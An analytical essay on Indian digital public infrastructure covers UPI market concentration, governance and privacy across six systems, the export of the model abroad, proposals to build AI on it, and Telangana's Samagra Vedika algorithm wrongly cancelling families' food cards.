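Two apps dominate UPI. PhonePe, owned by the American retailer Walmart, handled 45.1 percent of UPI payments in October 2026 and Google Pay handled 31.9 percent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share was 77 percent, down from 85.1 percent two years earlier.

Jeremy Light, who writes a newsletter on payments, found that 44 bank apps together started only 2.9 percent of UPI payments in February 2026. T. Rabi Sankar, a deputy governor of the RBI, blamed the banks, telling a banking conference that they had conceded the market to a handful of technology firms, according to The Morning Context's *RBI can’t wish away fintechs from UPI just yet*.

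NPCI announced in November 2020 that no outside app should handle more than 30 percent of UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. It gave existing apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to 31 December 2026. By 30 November, people familiar with the matter had told Business Standard that NPCI would probably extend it again, but for less time than before. NPCI had not made a decision. One of them also raised the possibility of a higher cap.

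Even if NPCI enforces the cap, it will work slowly, because an app above the limit would have to stop signing up new users but its existing users could keep making payments. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says that UPI has 450 million users and could gain 600 million more. If every user made the same number of payments and PhonePe kept all of its current users, about 225 million new users would have to join other apps before PhonePe's share fell to 30 percent. New users would probably make fewer payments at first, so the number needed could be even higher.

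Nigam argues that the cap is unnecessary because nothing stops a rival from entering such a large market. Rahul Chari, a co-founder of PhonePe, adds that customers can easily switch apps. Switching is largely easy now, but it was harder when the leading apps were growing. In UPI's early years, someone who knew only a friend's mobile number could pay that friend only if both used the same app. A report by the brokerage Emkay, summarised by NewsX, concluded that this favoured apps with many users and enough money to run without income. NPCI later removed the obstacle by introducing a central directory of numbers, but by then many people had chosen their app.

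The planned merchant fee could help or hurt smaller apps. Business Standard reported hopes that it would give them money to attract customers. Experts in Free Press Journal's *UPI MDR Return May Strengthen PhonePe, Google Pay & Paytm’s Merchant Dominance* expected the largest companies to benefit most because they already serve so many merchants. The planned split supports the second view, since an app's income would rise with the payments it carries. Smaller apps would earn something, but PhonePe would have much more money to spend on competing with them.

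### How UPI compares with five other systems

In *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India*, Trikanad, Katira and colleagues (2026) compared UPI with five other Indian systems. They examined who owns and governs each system, whether people can avoid it, who has a financial interest in it, what data it collects, and how open and secure it is. They relied mainly on laws, rules, press notices and official documents, but also used research, news reports and company material. This method works well for comparing the government's promises with its own rules, but it reveals less about how a closed system behaves day to day.

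| System | Who runs it | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|
| FASTag (road tolls) | NPCI and a highways company, both with public and private shareholders | None on record |
| Aadhaar eKYC | UIDAI, a public authority | None |
| DigiLocker | A division of the IT ministry | Two, both after launch |
| Account Aggregator (financial data sharing) | Private companies with RBI licences | One, in 2016 |
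| Bharat Connect (bill payments) | A for-profit subsidiary of NPCI | Before launch |
| UPI | NPCI | None |

Trikanad and colleagues conclude that private companies carry out key functions, sometimes including oversight, and that the public can hardly scrutinise these companies. This fits the payment and financial systems better than the two run by government bodies. The researchers also call NPCI a private consortium, which is misleading because state-owned banks hold a majority. Their finding on participation is firmer, since none of the six systems, including the two run by government, had a working forum where the public could influence decisions.

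They found that UPI's core software is closed and that only approved companies can use its API. Restricting who can connect to a system that moves money is reasonable. But UPI's technical specifications were once public and are no longer available, which is harder to justify because reading them does not give anyone access to the system. FOSS United, an Indian free-software group, has asked NPCI to release both the specifications and the software so that other countries could use them.

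The study's harshest finding is that these systems worsen the privacy problems of ordinary commercial services, partly by using government identifiers to link records. UPI links each payment to a phone number, a bank account or Aadhaar, and Bharat Connect's bill records feed into credit profiles. UPI's reach is a stronger reason for concern than the identity link, because card companies also know who their customers are. Trikanad and colleagues describe UPI as optional but nearly unavoidable. A customer who dislikes how PhonePe handles data can change apps but cannot keep a UPI payment out of NPCI's records.

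### Whether concentration amounts to capture

Defenders of UPI reply, as Tiwari and colleagues did, that its common rules let private firms compete. In *The organisation of digital payments in India*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Frost and colleagues (2024) attribute UPI's growth to the ease of building apps for it, payments that work across different apps and QR codes, free transfers for users, and the partnership with private firms. In a shorter version of the paper, they say that strict rules govern how companies store and use UPI data.

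UPI handled more than 15 billion payments a month when their paper appeared and 24.72 billion in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). It is hard to say how much each feature contributed to this growth, but private firms probably mattered a good deal. The banks had the same access to UPI and, as Sankar complained, left most of the market to others.

Cornelli and colleagues call UPI's architecture open, while Trikanad and colleagues say its claims to openness fail. Both can be right, because rival companies can connect to UPI but outsiders cannot inspect its software or take part in decisions. Letting rivals connect does not help the borrower in Kodali's chapter, who wants to know what a company has done with her data.

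Whether UPI has been privately captured depends on who controls it and who profits from it. PhonePe and Google Pay do not control UPI the way a company controls a network it owns. They cannot stop a customer from paying someone who uses another app, and they have lost eight percentage points of market share in two years even though NPCI has not enforced its cap on market share. Their profit from UPI is harder to judge because much of it comes from loans and other products they sell to UPI users.

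Phenomenal World describes an online consumer market as the prize for opening state systems to private firms, so on its account those profits are not an accident. That explains why the apps were welcome, but a shared system that helps companies find customers can still benefit those customers.

The best evidence of capture so far is NPCI's delay in enforcing its own market-share cap. It has postponed the cap twice and may do so again, partly because enforcement would inconvenience the people who depend on the two apps. Companies that have outgrown the regulator's limit have some power over the system, even if they never asked for the delay. The evidence of capture will be considerably stronger if NPCI raises the cap to fit PhonePe's share.

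## Promoting the model abroad and building AI on it

Kodali wrote about "building India as an economic model" in The Wire in 2023, but he had explained the economics in a 2021 essay for Tatsat Chronicle, *The Makings of a Digital Panopticon*. He argued that the government built systems such as Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker to collect people's data and share it with companies, and that this would turn those people into consumers. Private-sector "volunteers" propose the systems and help build them, and open APIs then give companies access to the data. He called this "privatisation of the commons" and compared it to public-private partnerships in airports and railways.

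Kodali lists UPI among other names but offers no evidence there about who profits from payments. He does not discuss the G20 or the countries that copy India's systems in either piece, so the detailed argument about exports comes from other people.

### What India offers other countries

People who talk about India exporting its model may mean any of four things, which give the other country very different amounts of control.

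| What India offers | What the other country gets | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| G20 definition and repository | A shared vocabulary, suggested principles and a catalogue of systems | India maintains the repository; nobody enforces the principles |
| Cooperation agreements | Technical advice and help with copying Indian platforms | The receiving government decides what to build |
| Open-source identity software | Code that it can run and change | The receiving government and any contractors it hires |
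| UPI links | Payments to and from Indian bank accounts | NPCI on the Indian side, local institutions on the other |

In August 2023, during India's presidency, G20 ministers agreed to describe DPI as shared digital systems that should be secure, work with one another and give fair access to services across a whole society. Chaudhuri (2023), in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*, gives a sympathetic account of the talks and says that few negotiators had expected to agree. They reached agreement partly by keeping the text loose. The framework is "voluntary and suggested", and it allows proprietary software as well as open source.

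The ministers also warned that weak safeguards could lead to privacy violations and "improper and unlimited access to personal data". They endorsed an approach but did not certify that India's own systems met the description. Chaudhuri accepts that nobody can enforce the text but thinks its principles help to tell good DPI from bad. The principles would be more useful for this if someone were required to check systems against them.

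According to Rai (2023), in *The G20 and India’s Digital Public Infrastructure*, India also took on building the repository, to which countries contribute voluntarily. India has contributed more entries than any other country, which shows its enthusiasm more than the quality of the systems.

*India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists 24 countries with cooperation agreements as of February 2026. The bureau does not report what any of them has built since signing. Brazil is on the list, though it has its own instant payment system, Pix. Armenia, Sierra Leone, Suriname, and Antigua and Barbuda had all signed by mid-2023, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

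It also counts eight countries where UPI is "live", including Singapore, France and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore kept its own system, PayNow, and connected it to UPI, so the figure shows where UPI can be used for cross-border payments, not whether people in those countries use it to pay each other.

#### The Philippines

The Modular Open-Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), which Indian developers created for other countries, is the closest thing to an export of Aadhaar. The Press Information Bureau says that more than 25 countries are "adopting or exploring" it, but that count may include countries that have only discussed it as well as those with a working national system. RSIS names the Philippines and Morocco as the first adopters.

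The Philippines used MOSIP for PhilSys, a national identity system that records fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The legislature passed a law for PhilSys in 2018, before mass enrolment began, and the national statistics authority runs the system. Each person has a permanent number and a separate card number, and the authority can replace the card number. A replaceable number would have been useful in Andhra Pradesh, where the state published people's permanent Aadhaar numbers.

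MOSIP is more open than the systems Indians use every day, because a country that adopts it can read and change the code. Trikanad and colleagues found only scattered open-source code in India's DPI. The core software remained closed, so Indians cannot read or change it.

### The missing law

In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, Banerjee (2026) argues that more than a decade of Indian criticism has hardly affected how Aadhaar is described abroad. The press office's paper is evidence for this. It credits a system for direct welfare payments with helping to save 4.31 trillion rupees by removing duplicate and fake beneficiaries. It does not mention anyone who lost a benefit by mistake, or that economists have disputed the government's savings figures.

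A month after Banerjee's article, Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, objected that no Indian statute defines DPI or lists the safeguards it must have. They pointed out that NPCI writes UPI's rules while promoting its own payment app, BHIM, against the apps it regulates. In 2016, a committee commissioned by the finance ministry recommended that NPCI separate its infrastructure and regulatory roles, but the recommendation was not binding.

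Their other main example is DigiYatra, the airport facial recognition system. Its chief executive said in 2025 that it wanted "DPI status" so it could expand into hotels, offices and examinations, without explaining who could grant that status. The government had said that passengers' data stayed on their phones and went only to airports. In 2024, after millions of people had used the app, technical reporting alleged that it was also sending data to cloud servers associated with the contractor that built it.

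A statutory definition would not do much by itself. Aadhaar has its own act, and states still used its numbers to build data hubs. Rajkotwala and Jadhav are more convincing about the law's lack of a general duty to prove a system's claims before launch. India's data protection act requires impact assessments and audits only from organisations that the government has specially designated, so DigiYatra's operators had no such duty. Parliament could impose one on the operators of any very large system, whatever they call it.

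Defenders reply that no country has to adopt the model and that any country can adapt it. The Press Information Bureau describes the aim as "collaboration on architecture and design principles" rather than the export of a product. This answers the legal objection well, because a foreign system runs under foreign law, as PhilSys does. The gap in Indian law matters most to a country that copies the software without writing its own rules.

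They also say the model makes countries less dependent on foreign technology companies. OECD Development Matters (2023) published the argument that open-source software had left India "in complete charge" of its systems and would protect other countries' sovereignty too. In August 2026 an Indian minister told officials from the BRICS group of emerging economies that shared open-source frameworks would spare them high licensing costs, according to IANS's *Digital public infrastructure key to sustainable development across Global South* (2026). Kapoor and Ray, writing before India's G20 presidency, argued that DPI also offered independence from systems such as SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments.

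Free code removes only some of this dependence, because a government still needs servers, engineers and usually contractors. Google has announced "DPI in a box", a ready-made identity system for governments that runs on Google's cloud, according to telecomlive's *After G20 consensus, Google to export India’s digital public infrastructure*. A country that bought it would depend on an American company to host a system based on an Indian idea.

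### The case for adding AI

In late 2023, Nandan Nilekani, who led Aadhaar, suggested that DPI might become "Digital Public Intelligence", according to Biometric Update. India's government took up the idea at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the National e-Governance Division's *Experts Discuss Role of Open Networks and Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), speakers there argued that AI's future would depend on shared infrastructure and open networks as well as better models, and gave examples from health care and farming.

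Pramod Varma, an engineer who worked on the designs of eSign, DigiLocker and UPI, makes the argument in more detail. In Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), he says India already has two things AI needs. Its infrastructure is programmable, because software can use every part of it through an API. It also has a trail of records, such as tax invoices and road toll receipts, which carry electronic signatures so that a computer can verify them. Start-ups would then build the services.

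Much of this is sensible. An AI model that works in a farmer's language is more useful if it can also confirm who she is, check her invoices and move money. Varma's forecast is much less credible. He predicts that in ten years, countries that put AI on top of DPI will have done "10x or 50x better" economically than countries without it. He does not say what he would measure. If he means growth rates, and a country without DPI grew by 2 percent a year, even the lower figure would require a country with DPI to grow by 20 percent a year, which would make its economy about six times as large in a decade.

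Varma also said that India's privacy act gives people control over their data. When he spoke, the act's main duties were more than a year from taking effect. Even once they take effect, the state will not need consent to process people's data for benefits.

#### A loan through an AI agent

UIDAI's chairperson, Neelkanth Mishra, has described a possible service that would let people use AI agents to prove their identity. In *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Mishra says that Aadhaar now handles about 100 million identity checks a day and is preparing for 250 to 300 million. In a hypothetical example that combines his proposal with existing systems, a farmer in Telangana could use such an agent to borrow money for seed.

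1. She tells the agent in Telugu what she needs. It may get the amount wrong, and she may not notice if it doesn't read the request back to her.
2. The agent uses Aadhaar to prove her identity to a lender. The check can show that she authorised the agent, but not that she understood this particular loan. If she gave it broad permission, it could agree to things she never wanted.
3. The agent asks for her bank records through a consent manager. The consent manager cannot read them, but the lender can. If the agent can too, the company that runs it might use them to sell her insurance.
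4. The lender's model sets her interest rate. She cannot see how, which was Kodali's complaint about credit scores. The agent's company could also steer her to a lender that pays it a commission.
5. The money arrives through UPI, and the agent sets up automatic repayments. Any earlier mistake now costs her money every month.

Good design would prevent some of these problems. Mishra also described selective data sharing, which could let the lender confirm that the farmer is an adult without learning her date of birth. Summit speakers also discussed the risks. A panellist in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed inclusion, integrity and safeguards among the priorities for governments, and News On AIR's *Session on Governing Safe and Responsible AI within DPI* (2026) describes a session on accountability. It is harder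 to decide who must compensate the farmer when the agent, the lender and the identity system each worked as designed but she still got the wrong loan.

### Samagra Vedika

Telangana has long used linked government records to make automated decisions. Its system, Samagra Vedika, comes from Posidex Technologies. The Hyderabad police first used it in 2016 to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on its subsidised food scheme the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024).

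When a family applies for a food card, the system searches as many as 30 databases for anything that would make the family ineligible, such as a car or a government job. Officials must consult the result before deciding, and they can overrule it only if they give reasons and evidence.

#### How the matching works

Samagra Vedika links records by statistical comparison, whereas the three registers in the earlier example were linked by a common number. Amnesty International (2024) explains the technique, which engineers call entity resolution. The software first cleans the records and groups those that look similar. The grouping is necessary because the state had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. The software then scores how alike two records are, using details such as name, address, date of birth and father's name. Finally,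 it groups the records that seem to belong to one person.

Someone has to choose the score at which the software treats two records as the same person. Suppose the records of "Syed Ali", who pulls a rickshaw, and "Syed Hyder Ali", who owns a car, score 0.84. With a cut-off of 0.80, the software matches them and the rickshaw puller's family loses its rice. A cut-off of 0.90 would avoid that mistake but miss a real car owner whose misspelt records score 0.86. Amnesty International points out that a government that bought the system to save money has a reason to prefer the lower cut-off.

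Samagra Vedika is a record-matching system that, by the government's account, uses machine learning to decide which records belong together. The eligibility test that follows is an ordinary rule under which a family with a car does not get a card. Nobody outside has been able to check the matching. The state refused to release the source code, citing Posidex's rights. Amnesty International planned to test the company's general matching product with invented records but could not get access because of the cost.

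#### The families who lost their cards

The names in the example are real, though the scores are not. Syed Ali was the husband of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, and the system wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali's car. Officials had cancelled the family's card in 2016, and they rejected its renewal in 2021 because of the car. With a charity's help, Bee traced the car's real owner. Officials admitted the error but then told her that the family's income was too high, which the investigation found was untrue. Kodali had warned in his 2021 essay that software flaws could ruin people's finances without their understanding why.

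Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations, since the state only began using it for food in 2016. Deccan Herald also reported that the cancellations followed a central government directive and took 17 criteria into account.

In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. By July, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications they received and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. These approvals indicate that thousands of families lost food they were entitled to. If officials approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total would be about 37,000. The Pulitzer Center's investigation concludes that at least 7.5 percent of the cards were wrongly rejected. That goes too far, because only about a quarter of the affected families applied,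 and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so. The true rate could also be higher, because some eligible families may have died out, moved away or given up.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, replied that the old system of personal inspection had been opaque and corrupt, and that departments had found the new one very accurate. The government put the rate of wrongly assigned cars and houses below 5 percent. Ranjan's point about corruption is fair, and nobody has published a comparison of the two systems' errors. But even a small error rate affects many people in a state of more than 30 million, and appeals have become harder. S. Q. Masood, the activist who brought the Supreme Court case, said that local officials could once explain a refusal but now "just don't know".

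The courts have given families only partial relief. In November 2023 the state's High Court found that another woman, Maher Bee, was eligible for a card whenever the government next issued them. According to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), two months later the state was using Samagra Vedika to assess applications for new cards. Other states, including Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, have been building similar systems.

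#### What the case means for Kodali's argument

Kodali described Samagra Vedika to Deccan Herald as one integrated database of all Telangana's citizens. G. T. Venkateswara Rao, a state official, replied that it only combined departments' data to help poor people get their benefits. Rao also told HuffPost India that the state did not profile people in general. Kodali's description is closer to what the HuffPost India reporter saw when an official typed in a sports star's name and, within seconds, brought up 12 linked records and a family tree.

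The case supports his argument about Aadhaar less well, because Telangana offered Samagra Vedika to the central government in 2018 as a way to profile people without Aadhaar. A correctly recorded Aadhaar number might even have distinguished Syed Ali from Syed Hyder Ali. The case better supports his broader worry about joining records. It also shows how easily a government can do without the consent that speakers praised at the 2026 summit. Rao said that Telangana did not need people's consent because its departments already held the data.

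### Voter photographs and facial recognition

Kodali does not set out a general position on AI in these writings, although his chapter in the book by Manzar and colleagues appears in a part called "Unpacking AI Ethics". He has, however, complained about particular systems. By 2019 he had gone to court to demand transparency about the algorithms used to prepare electoral rolls, according to The Leaflet's *Srinivas Kodali*.

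In August 2025 Kodali complained to Telangana's chief electoral officer about a facial recognition system that the state used to verify pensioners and people renewing driving licences. The News Minute's *‘Telangana govt under BRS used electoral roll photos for facial recognition’* (the BRS party governed the state until 2023) describes his evidence, a February 2023 presentation by the state's IT department that showed the system comparing people's selfies with their voter card photographs. Kodali argued that election law allowed officials to collect those photographs only for elections. He told Deccan Chronicle that there was "no consent screen, no opt-out, and no independent check".

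The service benefits frail pensioners, who can prove they are alive without travelling to an office. The state could have offered this by asking them for a new photograph. According to The Reporters' Collective, Posidex denied that its pension application interacted with any database, but the presentation contradicted that denial.

This is Kodali's best evidence for the claim about AI, because the state collected identity data for one purpose and used it to run an AI system for another. According to BOOM, the system also sometimes failed to recognise a person from their own photograph, with match scores as low as 34 to 50 percent. Kodali asked the electoral officer to order an independent inquiry and to have every other agency delete its copies of the photographs.
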